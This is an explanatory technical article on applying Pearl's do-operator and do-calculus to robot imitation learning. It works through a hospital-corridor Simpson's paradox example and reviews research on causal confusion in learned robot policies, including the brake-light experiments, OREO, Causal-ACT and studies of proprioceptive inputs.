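# Interventional causal reasoning in learned robot controllers: using Pearl's do-operator against spurious correlations

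## Predicting from records and predicting the effect of an action

Causal reasoning in robot learning uses explicit cause-and-effect models to build controllers that keep working when their surroundings change. Its central tool is the do-operator, a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1995. The notation distinguishes setting a quantity to a value from observing that it has that value. Robotics needs this distinction because many controllers learn from recordings, and a recording shows which things occurred together but not which of them caused the others.

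A learned controller, usually called a policy, is a function that turns the robot's observations (camera images, joint angles, perhaps an instruction) into actions. In behavior cloning, a common way to get a policy, an expert performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer logs what the expert observed and did. Each log is called a demonstration. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy until its output for every logged observation is close to the expert's action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the usual measures of closeness. For continuous actions, like a steering angle, the measure is the squared distance between the two actions. For actions chosen from a small set, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's choice. Neither measure depends on why the expert acted.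 Behavior cloning is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure used to train a classifier to label photographs.

Unlike a classifier's next photograph, a robot's next observation depends on its last action, so a small error can take the robot to a state the expert seldom visited, where the policy has had little training and is more likely to err again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visited can make as many as T²ε errors, in expectation, over T steps under its own control. With one error per thousand and 100 steps, that is up to 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act, asks the expert to label the states it reaches with the right action,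 and retrains on everything collected so far.

A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of training and use. In a covariate shift, only the frequency of the inputs changes, and the right response to each input stays the same. For example, a robot that drifts too close to a wall faces a covariate shift because the expert's logs contain few views of a wall from 20 centimeters, but the right response to such a view has not changed.

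Shifts between training and use do the most damage to policies that rely on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the right action that holds in the training data although the feature neither causes nor justifies the action. Such links are harmless and even useful while conditions match those in training. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, call a model's reliance on them "a feature, not a bug", since a learner that ignored a working predictor would waste information. But a policy that relies on such a link can choose the wrong action once the link no longer holds.

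### A robot on a wet floor

Take an invented example. A human operator drives a delivery robot along a hospital corridor and chooses, for each run, between fast and slow. The floor is wet on 30% of runs. The operator watches the floor, and drives fast on 90% of dry runs but only 10% of wet ones. Over 10,000 runs the log looks like this:

| Floor | Speed | Runs | Slips | Slip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
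| Dry | Fast | 6,300 | 126 | 2% |
| Dry | Slow | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| Wet | Fast | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Wet | Slow | 2,700 | 270 | 10% |

Slow driving is safer on either floor, by a factor of two on dry floors and four on wet ones, but an analyst who has only the speed and slip columns would see the opposite pattern. Slips occurred in 246 of the 6,600 fast runs, so P(slip | fast), the probability of a slip given that the run was fast, is 3.7%. They occurred in 277 of the 3,400 slow runs, or 8.1%, which is more than twice the rate. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because about 95% of the fast runs took place on dry floors and 79% of the slow runs on wet ones.

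Someone who knows only that the operator drove fast this morning should expect a slip with probability 3.7%, but that figure is a very poor guide for deciding how to drive.

To get the advice right one needs a structural causal model, a set of equations saying how each variable comes about from its direct causes and from noise. For the corridor there are three:

- floor = f₁(u₁)
- speed = f₂(floor, u₂)
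- slip = f₃(floor, speed, u₃)

The u terms stand for everything outside the model, such as the mopping schedule, the operator's haste or a worn wheel. The model includes a probability distribution over them, and here they are independent of one another. The equals signs work like assignments in a computer program, with the right side determining the left, as Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019) stress in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*. For example, wetting the floor slows the operator down, but changing the operator's speed has no effect on the floor. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its direct effect gives the causal graph: floor → speed, floor → slip, speed → slip. The floor is a confounder, a common cause of speed and slipping that would make the two correlated even if speed had no effect on slipping.

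The expression do(speed = fast) means: delete the second equation, write "speed = fast" in its place, and leave the other two alone. In the graph, the arrow from floor to speed disappears, which is why people call the operation graph surgery. The idea is older than the notation. Hünermund and Bareinboim trace it to the economists Strotz and Wold, who in 1960 described controlling a variable as "wiping out" its equation. In the altered model the floor no longer influences the speed, so fast runs happen on floors as they come, 70% dry and 30% wet:

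- P(slip | do(fast)) = 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40% = 13.4%
- P(slip | do(slow)) = 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%

The ranking flips. (That 3.7% turns up in both calculations, once for fast runs observed and once for slow runs imposed, is an accident of the numbers.)

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives a medical example with the same structure. Physicians give the better of two treatments to the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom would recover on either, and the other, slightly harmful treatment to everyone else. If the harm is 10 percentage points, the paper's formulas give observed recovery rates of 0% for the better treatment and 37.5% for the worse one. If all patients received the same treatment, 40% would recover on the better one and 30% on the worse one.

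Park and Lee also describe Pearl's hierarchy of such questions, which runs from seeing to doing to imagining. Imagining covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in one recorded situation had something been different. An example is whether this morning's slip would have happened if the operator had gone slowly. Answering this requires inferring the noise terms of that run and keeping them fixed while changing the speed.

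### What carries over when conditions change

Suppose the hospital starts mopping more often and wet runs rise from 30% to 60%. Only the first equation has changed, so the analyst can keep all four slip rates and put in the new floor frequencies:

- P(slip | do(fast)) = 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 40% = 24.8%
- P(slip | do(slow)) = 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4%

This update requires only a new count of wet floors, with no new slip records. The observed rates also change, to 7.4% for fast runs and 9.4% for slow ones if the operator keeps the old habits, but these cannot be calculated from the old rates of 3.7% and 8.1% alone. The old rates combine the slip mechanism, how often floors are wet, and the operator's habits, so a change in any of the three makes them inaccurate.

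The calculation assumes that changing how one variable is determined leaves the equations for the others unchanged, which Kaddour and colleagues call the principle of independent mechanisms. This assumption can fail. If the hospital had also switched to a slicker floor polish, the third equation would have changed, all four slip rates would be out of date, and no reweighting would correct the 24.8%. A causal model can therefore account for a change only if someone has identified where in the model it occurs.

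Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, gives the general recipe. Researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want the effect in New York, where people are older. With z for age and a star for New York, the answer is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

which is the corridor sum with ages in place of floors. Pearl follows it with a warning example. Let z be language proficiency, which affects neither treatment nor outcome and only reflects age, and let the two cities have the same age distribution but differ in how proficiency depends on age. The frequencies of z differ just as before, yet the right move is to carry the Los Angeles result over unchanged. Reweighting by whatever happens to look different is a mistake, and only the graph shows when.

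### The back-door formula and its conditions

The corridor calculation is an instance of back-door adjustment:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here z runs over the values of the adjustment variables Z. The formula for the ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x), differs only in its last factor, which is P(z | x) instead of P(z). Intervening weights each floor by how often it occurs across all runs, rather than only on fast runs as conditioning does.

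The formula holds when Z meets the back-door criterion, which has two parts in the version that Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give. No member of Z may be a descendant of X, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from X to it. And Z must block every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X, the "back door". A path here is any chain of links, whichever way the arrows point. Z blocks a path in either of two ways:

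- some member of Z lies on the path at a point where two arrowheads do not meet;
- the path runs through a point where two arrowheads do meet (a collider), and neither that point nor any of its descendants is in Z.

The corridor has one back-door path, speed ← floor → slip, and the floor blocks it.

The formula also requires that every action have some chance of occurring at every value of Z, a condition Zeng and colleagues list as positivity. The 40% slip rate comes from the 300 runs in which the operator drove fast on a wet floor. If a more careful operator had never done so, that row would be empty and the formula could not be computed. This is likely to be a persistent problem with robot data, because good demonstrators consistently choose the same action in the same conditions, which leaves the rows for other actions empty.

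Adjusting for every logged variable is not always safe. Hünermund and Bareinboim give the example of estimating the effect of a college degree on earnings. Occupation is a collider because it depends on both the degree and unobserved causes that also affect earnings. Comparing only people in the same occupation therefore creates a correlation between the degree and those unobserved causes.

Sometimes no set of logged variables satisfies the back-door criterion. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) notes that the criterion fails when the confounder between action and outcome is unobserved. Other methods, such as measuring a variable that carries the action's whole effect on the outcome, then work only in particular causal graphs. For chains of decisions, there is a sequential back-door criterion, which is relevant to cases like the simulated walking robots with a wind-blown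 compass in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026).

### The three rules of do-calculus

Back-door adjustment is a special case of Pearl's do-calculus, which consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(·). The aim is to reach an equal expression without do(·), which can then be estimated from records. Let X, Y, Z and W be separate sets of variables in a causal graph without loops. The notation Y ⊥ Z | X, W means that X and W together block every path between Y and Z.

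1. **Adding or dropping an observation.** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⊥ Z | X, W in the graph with all arrows into X cut. Once X has its imposed value and W is known, an observation of Z that carries no further information about Y can go.
2. **Exchanging an action for an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if Y ⊥ Z | X, W in the graph with all arrows into X and all arrows out of Z cut. Setting Z and seeing Z come to the same thing if, apart from Z's own effects, nothing connects Z with Y.
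3. **Adding or dropping an action.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⊥ Z | X, W in the graph with all arrows into X cut, and also all arrows into those members of Z that are not then ancestors of W. An action that has no way of affecting Y can go.

Deriving the corridor formula takes two of these rules. Ordinary probability expands P(slip | do(fast)) into a sum, over the two floor states, of P(slip | do(fast), floor) × P(floor | do(fast)). Rule 2 turns the first factor into P(slip | fast, floor) because, once the arrow out of speed is cut, the only connection left between speed and slip runs through the floor, and conditioning on the floor blocks it. Rule 3 turns the second factor into P(floor) because, once the arrow into speed is cut, the only path from speed to floor passes through slip, where two arrowheads meet, so speed and floor are independent. The result is the back-door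 formula, which contains no do-operator.

Rule 1 would apply if the log also included whether a cleaner's cart stood in the corridor. Given the floor's condition and the imposed speed, the cart adds no information about slipping, so the analyst can drop it.

Pearl proved that the rules never yield a false equation and conjectured that no others are needed. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) proves the conjecture. So if no sequence of these rules removes the do from an expression, the question can't be answered from passive records, however many there are, unless someone adds assumptions to the graph.

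### When records cannot settle the matter

A causal quantity is identifiable if it can be determined from records and a set of assumptions, such as those in a graph. In Pearl's definition, this means that any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution of records also give the same value for the quantity. Finding two such models that give different values is enough to show that the quantity is not identifiable.

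If the hospital log omits the floor column, two different models can produce the same proportions of speeds and slips. The first is the corridor model described above. In the second, the floor has no effect. The operator arbitrarily chooses fast on 66% of runs, and the wheels grip worse at low speed, so speed alone causes a slip rate of 3.7% when fast and 8.1% when slow. P(slip | do(fast)) is 13.4% in the first model and 3.7% in the second. Logging more runs would make the observed rates more precise but would not resolve this difference.

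Restoring the floor column helps only if we know whether the floor affects speed or speed affects the floor. If the robot were a floor scrubber that left more water behind the slower it went, speed would cause wetness. The four-row table could be the same, but speed would no longer have a back-door path, and adjusting for the floor would violate the back-door criterion because the floor would be a descendant of speed. The plain observed rates would then be the right answer, and driving fast really would be safer.

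Graphs that imply the same conditional independences, like these two, are Markov equivalent. Methods that infer graphs from observations can narrow the choice only to a set of equivalent graphs, as *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) summarizes. In the corridor, every two variables are dependent whether or not the third is held fixed, so the arrows could follow any of the six orderings of the three variables and still fit the log.

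Records alone usually do not determine the effects of actions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states that the distribution of observations never determines all the interventional distributions without added assumptions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a related theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not fully determine interventional quantities.

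The missing information may come from background knowledge, such as a cleaner's report that the floor was wet before the robot arrived. It may also come from a mathematical assumption about the equations. For instance, assuming that the noise in each equation is independent of the causes singles out one graph under some restrictions. Kaddour and colleagues caution that assumptions in this field often can't be tested with the available data.

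The effect of speed on slipping can also be estimated by experiment. If a coin flip sets the speed, the floor can't influence it, so the slip rates in fast and slow runs directly estimate the probabilities of 13.4% and 3.7%. According to *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (2026), robotics has an advantage here because an operator can instruct a robot to act differently. Ordinary operation can therefore produce interventional data that are expensive or impossible to obtain in other fields. However, in 1,000 coin-flip runs in the corridor, the robot would drive fast on a wet floor about 150 times and slip in about 60 of them, compared with 12 such slips per 1,000 runs under the operator's own habits. Learning by experiment which actions are dangerous requires taking those actions, which is one reason to run the experiments in simulation.

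### What moves the expert, and what the robot's action brings about

X denotes what the robot observes, A an action and Y an outcome. Researchers apply the do-operator to robot policies for two purposes. Some want to know whether the expert would act differently if someone changed a feature of the scene (P(A | do(X))). Others want to know what happens if the robot takes a given action (P(Y | do(A))).

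de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, concern themselves with the expert. They argue that one can model any shift in the robot's observations as an intervention on X, so that a policy which gets P(A | do(X)) right will hold up under such shifts.

Suppose the cleaner's cart stands in the corridor whenever someone has just mopped. A policy cloned from camera images could learn to rely on the cart, which is larger and easier to see than a film of water, and it would match the operator's recorded choices very well. But moving the cart into a dry corridor would not change how fast the operator drives, so P(A | do(cart)) = P(A). If the cleaners start parking the cart elsewhere, a policy that relies on it will drive fast on wet floors, where 40% of fast runs end in a slip.

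Knowing what causes the operator's actions helps a robot only to the extent that the operator drives well. A perfect copy of the operator slips on 523 of 10,000 runs (5.2%) because the operator sometimes drives fast on wet floors. A robot that always drove slowly would slip on 3.7% of runs, which is P(slip | do(slow)). However, this probability doesn't help identify what the operator was looking at.

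One purpose also calls for expert responses as evidence, and the other for recorded outcomes. Their failures have easily confused names, causal confusion and causal delusion, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses both. De Haan and colleagues' term causal confusion describes a cloned policy that relies on a correlate of the expert's action instead of its cause. The term causal delusion comes from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), which argues that a sequence model must treat its own past actions as interventions.

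The choice of Y in P(Y | do(A)) determines whether the result is relevant to safety. A collision, a fall or a toppled object is an unsafe outcome, while a late parcel or an empty gripper is only a task failure. Either can happen without the other. The hospital robot may skid into a visitor and still deliver on time, or it may move slowly and safely but arrive too late.

Published results often combine prediction from records with prediction of an action's effect. In an experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls coincided with a white background. The trained policy often pulled horizontally when the background was white, which made the upper book fall, and it succeeded on 44% of trials.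 A method that scores individual demonstrations by their contribution to failure identified the horizontal pulls against a white background, and rebalancing the data accordingly raised success to 84%. Another method, which trained classifiers to distinguish failed states from successful ones, instead identified the stacked book, which was present in the failures but did not cause them.

The gain is large, but the success rate counts both a fallen book and a harmless missed pull as failures, so it does not show how many fewer books fell. Some driving studies report harmful failures separately. For example, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from driving in the near-photorealistic video game GTA-V that list collisions separately from distance driven and number of interventions.

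## Finding which inputs an expert's actions depend on: the brake-light experiments

Much of the research on causal confusion in robot policies goes back to an illustration by de Haan and colleagues. Two identical neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives the full view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same view with the dashboard blacked out. Both predict the recorded driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on. When the first network controls the car, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network doesn't start braking.

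An extra input has made the policy worse, which de Haan and colleagues treat as the telltale symptom of what they mostly call "causal misidentification". Later authors call it "causal confusion", a term from the paper's title. De Haan and colleagues point to the same symptom in published driving results, where the extra input was the car's recent path.

### What the recordings leave open

In the causal graph, the observation at each moment consists of n inputs, X₁ to Xₙ. Arrows run from some of these inputs to the expert's action A, and the learner doesn't know which. The previous observation and action, together labelled Z, influence all the inputs, which makes Z a confounder. For example, a pedestrian who made the driver brake a moment ago is probably still in the road, and the brake light is on because of that earlier braking. The light therefore predicts braking, although no arrow runs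 from it to the action. Switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake.

De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy needs the correct causal graph to keep working under such changes. They prove that a model must have the expert's true graph if it gives the correct P(A | do(X)) for all values of the inputs. The proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Intervening on X cuts the arrows into X, so an input is then independent of the action exactly when the graph has no arrow from that input to the action. Two models that give the same P(A | do(X)) for every intervention must therefore have the same arrows.

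In this graph, though, the do-operator changes nothing wherever the data reach. All the expert's reasons for acting are among the inputs, so the second rule of do-calculus gives P(A | do(X = x)) = P(A | X = x) for every complete observation x in the recordings. The difficulty is with observations that are rare or missing, such as a pedestrian in the road while the light is still off. For those situations, a rule based on the pedestrian and a rule based on the light fit the recordings equally well. (This is also why some researchers class the fault as covariate shift.)

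Statistical tests on the recordings did not find the arrows either. De Haan and colleagues tried them on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The expert uses the car's two ordinary inputs, and they added the previous action as a third. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the added input carried 0.654. Given Z, the figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, so a standard discovery algorithm would classify none of the three as a cause. The car's new state follows almost entirely from its last state and action, so once Z is known, the inputs provide little more information about the expert's action. This violates faithfulness, and De Haan and colleagues expect the same problem wherever part of the state follows deterministically from the past.

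### One network for every subset of inputs

Their method first trains a policy for every possible answer and then looks for the best one. A mask G is a list of n zeros and ones, with a one for each input that the policy may use. There are 2ⁿ masks, too many to train a network for each, so a single network handles them all:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

The symbol ⊙ means item-by-item multiplication, which sets the hidden inputs to zero. The network also receives the mask, so it can distinguish an input that happens to be zero from one that is hidden. During training, the computer draws masks at random, with all 2ⁿ equally likely, and adjusts the network to predict the expert's action from the visible inputs.

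The search through the masks can use either of two sources of evidence. If the task has a score, the computer runs the policies:

1. Draw a mask, with probability proportional to exp(w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ). All weights w start at zero, so at first every mask is equally likely.
2. Run the policy with that mask for one episode and record the total reward.
3. Refit the weights by linear regression of reward on masks, using all episodes so far.
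4. Repeat, and at the end keep the inputs with positive weights.

If an expert can answer questions, the computer instead collects situations by running a mixture of the policies. It selects those where the policies disagree most, gets the expert's action for each, and scores each mask by how well its policy predicts those actions.

An invented car with three inputs shows both searches at work. The inputs are a pedestrian ahead, a red signal and the brake light. The expert brakes for pedestrians and red signals. Most recorded frames show open road, and the recordings happen to miss the instants when the driver's foot moves, so the light is on in exactly those frames where the driver is braking. Suppose that whenever the light is visible, the network relies on it, since that one input predicts every recorded action. On the road such a policy never brakes. A policy without the light brakes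 for whichever hazards it can detect. The test drive has one pedestrian and one red signal, and the reward is the number of hazards for which the car brakes:

| Other visible inputs | Reward, light hidden | Reward, light visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 |
| Signal | 1 | 0 |
| Pedestrian and signal | 2 | 0 |

After one drive with each of the eight masks, the regression weight of an input is the average reward with it visible minus the average with it hidden. The pedestrian's weight is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the signal's weight is also 0.5. The light's weight is 0 − 1 = −1. Keeping only the inputs with positive weights gives the correct mask. If the search continued, the next mask drawn would show the pedestrian with probability 62% and the light with probability 27%. The chance of drawing the correct mask would be 28%, up from 12.5% at the start.

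The regression gives each input a single weight, regardless of which other inputs are visible. Because of this simplification, the fitted model here predicts a reward of 1.5 for the best mask, when the actual reward is 2. But the simplification keeps the search manageable, since 30 inputs have more than a billion possible masks and the regression fits only 30 weights and a constant.

If an expert is available, two questions are enough to single out one mask. The eight policies differ in whether they brake in two situations missing from the recordings: a pedestrian ahead with the brake light off, and a red signal with the brake light off. The expert would brake in both, and only one mask produces a policy that does the same.

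Querying the expert shows how the expert's actions A respond to changes in the inputs X, or P(A | do(X)), while test drives show how actions affect the reward Y, or P(Y | do(A)). A search that selects inputs by reward could therefore keep one that the expert never used, if it happened to raise the reward.

Test drives are also dangerous, like the coin-flip runs in the hospital corridor. In six of the eight, the car hits the pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues propose using test drives partly because it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a learner gets into. But the candidate policies then have to go through those situations themselves, and most of these policies use the wrong inputs.

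### Results on simulated tasks and video games

De Haan and colleagues used five tasks: MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers made a confounded version of each task by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In MountainCar and Hopper, this action appeared as an extra number at a position unknown to the learner, and in the Atari games it appeared as a symbol drawn on the screen.

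Plain behavior cloning predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, with or without the previous action added to its inputs. With only the original inputs, the policy's rewards approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, but with the previous action added, it needed far more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the confounded policy, which received the previous action, had the lower validation loss but played worse, so the usual check on held-out recordings would have selected the worse player.

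Searching by running policies closed most of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes, and the researchers confirmed that the search had found the true causes. On Hopper they compared it with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy by trial and error until a second network can't distinguish its behavior from the expert's. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well, but its results with and without the previous action as an input did not differ significantly, so it avoided the confusion without searching for causes. GAIL never did better than chance on the Atari games.

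The natural baseline for the expert-query mode is DAgger, which also queries the expert. The mask search earned higher rewards than DAgger with the same number of queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar, and tens of thousands on Hopper, to reach similar rewards. The comparison covers only the number of queries, because the mask search starts from a network that already contains all the candidate policies.

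Images need a further step because individual pixels can't be sorted into causes and nuisances. The researchers trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and, ideally, puts each independent feature of the scene into its own number. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Compression alone lowered performance somewhat. Relative to that lower baseline, running the policies recovered the full loss on Pong and UpNDown and part of it on Enduro. In Pong, the inputs that the search rejected encoded the added symbol, and those it kept encoded the ball and paddles.

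Querying the expert did not help on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. If so, that is awkward for the theory, which concerns which inputs the expert's actions depend on, because the searches that worked on images used the score.

The method also depends on having causes and nuisances in separate inputs. To test this, the researchers applied a fixed random rotation to MountainCar's three inputs, so that each new input blended the old ones. After 30 episodes of running policies, the reward was −137 with separate inputs and −145 with blended ones. After 20 expert questions, the rewards were −140 and −165, respectively. Each step subtracts one point in the standard version of the task, so blending made the car about 8 steps slower in the first case and 25 in the second. Blending hurts performance because when every input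 contains part of the previous action, no mask can remove that action without also removing part of the car's position and speed.

None of these experiments used a physical robot, and the authors say they validated the method only in synthetic settings. The experiments measured game scores and simulator rewards but did not count harmful failures separately.

### A less favorable re-test

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) tested the method on 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, plain cloning averaged 73.2%, De Haan and colleagues' network without the search averaged 71.7%, and the paper's own method, OREO, averaged 105.6%.

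OREO trains a network that assigns a code to each image patch, with similar objects getting similar codes. While the policy trains, OREO hides all patches that share a randomly chosen code, without identifying causes. A policy that relied only on the printed symbol would fail whenever the symbol was hidden, so training pushes it to use everything on the screen.

The 71.7% figure is weak evidence against interventions because it comes from a version that made none. A more relevant comparison covered six games and allowed 100 episodes of search. The search helped slightly, but OREO still did better on most of the games. The re-test also relied on a reconstruction because the public code covered only MountainCar. In that reconstruction, a policy trained on the β-VAE's output predicted the expert's actions no better than chance until the researchers also trained the β-VAE to predict actions.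 The step that turns images into separable inputs seems to be a bigger weakness than the search.

### Randomizing the starting state

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) replaces both kinds of search with an intervention on how each demonstration begins, which robot engineers can often control anyway. Suppose a researcher places the pedestrian at random at the start of every drive. The part of the image that shows the pedestrian and the driver's braking both vary with this placement. The brake light is off at the first instant wherever the pedestrian is, because the driver has not braked yet.

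For each input at the first time step, the algorithm looks for a variable in the starting state that is statistically dependent on both that input and some expert action within the next few steps. If it finds none, it permanently masks the input. Setting the starting state at random removes false dependencies that hidden common causes can create in ordinary starts. Without this randomization, if evening drives began with more pedestrians and a brighter dashboard, the dashboard would appear to depend on the pedestrians.

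Pfrommer and colleagues prove that with unlimited demonstrations the algorithm will almost surely never mask an input that the expert really uses. It may leave some spurious inputs in place. The proof assumes that:

- the causal graph is the same at every time step;
- the expert uses only observations that derive from the underlying state;
- the expert reacts within a fixed number of steps;
- the probability distributions involved are suitably continuous.

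The algorithm doesn't need a reward or further questions to the expert, and it never runs a half-trained policy. It needs measurements of the true starting state and starts that cover every possible state. Some of those starts could be dangerous for a human demonstrator, such as a car already sliding toward a wall.

As in the earlier work, the experiments ran only in simulation and scored policies by a control cost. They used 1,000 expert runs on CartPole (a cart that balances a pole) and 2,000 on Reacher (a two-joint arm that reaches for a target). The expert in both was an optimal-control program, and a colored square or a moving dot in the corner of the image revealed its previous action. The masked policy clearly beat plain cloning on both systems. On CartPole it came close to a policy trained with the corner covered by hand. On Reacher a gap remained, which Pfrommer and colleagues attribute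 to a β-VAE that did not fully separate the features.

### The mask search on a simulated two-armed robot

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, brought the search closer to current robot practice. They started from the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a policy that outputs a sequence of actions at once, here 100 steps covering two seconds of movement. Their version, Causal-ACT, masks the features that an ordinary image network extracts from the camera picture, then runs the reward-based search for 50 episodes.

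The simulated robot, ALOHA, had two arms. One arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to the other. During training, six other cubes lay at fixed positions on the table, and the researchers removed them for the test. They also compared domain randomization, which means training on scenes with randomly varied details, here the number, positions and colors of the distracting cubes.

| Policy | Successful transfers with no distracting cubes |
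| --- | --- |
| ACT | 23% |
| ACT, always six randomized cubes | 34% |
| ACT, one to six randomized cubes, equally likely | 91% |
| Causal-ACT, mask from the search | 82% |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | 48% |
| Causal-ACT, nothing masked | 2% |

With the six cubes in place, ACT succeeded 89% of the time and Causal-ACT 96%. ACT's drop from 89% to 23% is striking for such a small change in the scene, and the search recovered most of the loss. But the best of the four domain randomization settings did at least as well, and two intermediate settings reached 48% and 61%. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that their method outperforms domain randomization therefore holds for three of the four settings. A fairer claim is that Causal-ACT needs no new demonstrations, since it used the original ones plus 50 scored episodes. Randomization needed demonstrations in varied scenes, and it worked best when many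 of those scenes had few cubes, like the test.

The search probably did not find the causes of the expert's actions. The image network produces 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 features, and 50 episodes are too few to determine a separate weight for each. Random masks already raised success from 23% to 48%, which suggests that part of the gain comes from training with features missing, much as in OREO. If each feature is hidden with probability 1/2, about half are visible in every training example, give or take a few hundred, so the network never trained on anything like a complete image, which explains the 2% result.

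The scene used for the search also matters. In de Haan and colleagues' tasks, running a policy is enough to break the spurious link, because the previous action on the screen is now the policy's own. Distracting cubes, by contrast, stay where they are whatever the robot does. In the training scene, a policy that relied on the cubes could score as well as one that didn't, so the search could identify them as a distraction only in scenes where they had been moved or removed. Chen and colleagues do not say which scene they used. If they used the test scene, Causal-ACT had 50 scored attempts at the test condition that plain ACT did not.

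They also argue that the inputs don't need to be separated, contrary to de Haan and colleagues. They prove that the equation for the action has a unique solution even if the inputs influence one another, because the action does not cause itself within a time step. The proof seems correct, but a unique solution doesn't guarantee that a mask can isolate the action's causes, and with MountainCar's rotated inputs no mask could.

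### Choosing the inputs by hand on physical robots

The evidence from hardware comes from methods in which people, not a search, decide what the policy should use. (Some researchers run the experiments on inputs in simulation before moving to a robot.)

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, studied the robot's measurements of its own joint angles and hand position, which nearly every robot policy receives as input. They fine-tuned π₀, a large pretrained robot policy, to put a pen into a holder on a table 80 centimeters high. At that height, it succeeded in all 30 trials. With the table at 72 or 90 centimeters, it succeeded in none of 30.

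Then they shifted the measured state to compensate for the new table height, leaving the other inputs unchanged, and success returned to 30 of 30 at both heights. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, applied to the policy's input instead of the expert's, and it is good evidence that the measured state caused the failures. In the demonstrations, the hand's height above the floor had always matched its height above the table, so the policy could use one in place of the other.

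To fix this, they removed the measurements. With the usual wrist camera, the policy then succeeded in 30 of 30 trials at 72 centimeters and 17 of 30 at 90 centimeters. Using two wide-angle wrist cameras raised the result at 90 centimeters to 29 of 30. Across the real-world tasks, average success rose from 0% to 85% when the height changed and from 6% to 64% when objects or arms moved sideways. This method requires cameras that show everything relevant to the task. It also requires actions expressed as movements of the hand relative to its current position, because the same change in joint angles moves the hand differently in different poses.

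Researchers disagree about whether to call this causal confusion. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) notes that some studies found clear gains from adding a robot's own state to its camera images, while others found little gain or actual harm. One group attributes the harm to causal confusion and another to overfitting. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) suggests a related possibility, that a robot's initial pose may act as a shortcut for choosing how to carry out the task. The label makes little practical difference for Zhao and colleagues' robot, because the shifted input identifies the fault either way. However, their success rates do not separate harmless failures from harmful ones. A robot that moves as if the table were 80 centimeters high could push its hand into a 90-centimeter one, and that trial would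 count the same as one in which it did nothing for 30 seconds.

Another approach is to ask the demonstrator which objects matter. *RECON* (2024) had people attach small beacons to the relevant objects before demonstrating a task. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) combined physical markers with spoken descriptions. Its software blacks out everything in the training images except the indicated objects and trains the policy on what remains. A second network then learns to extract the same features from complete images, so the robot needs neither markers nor speech when it works alone.

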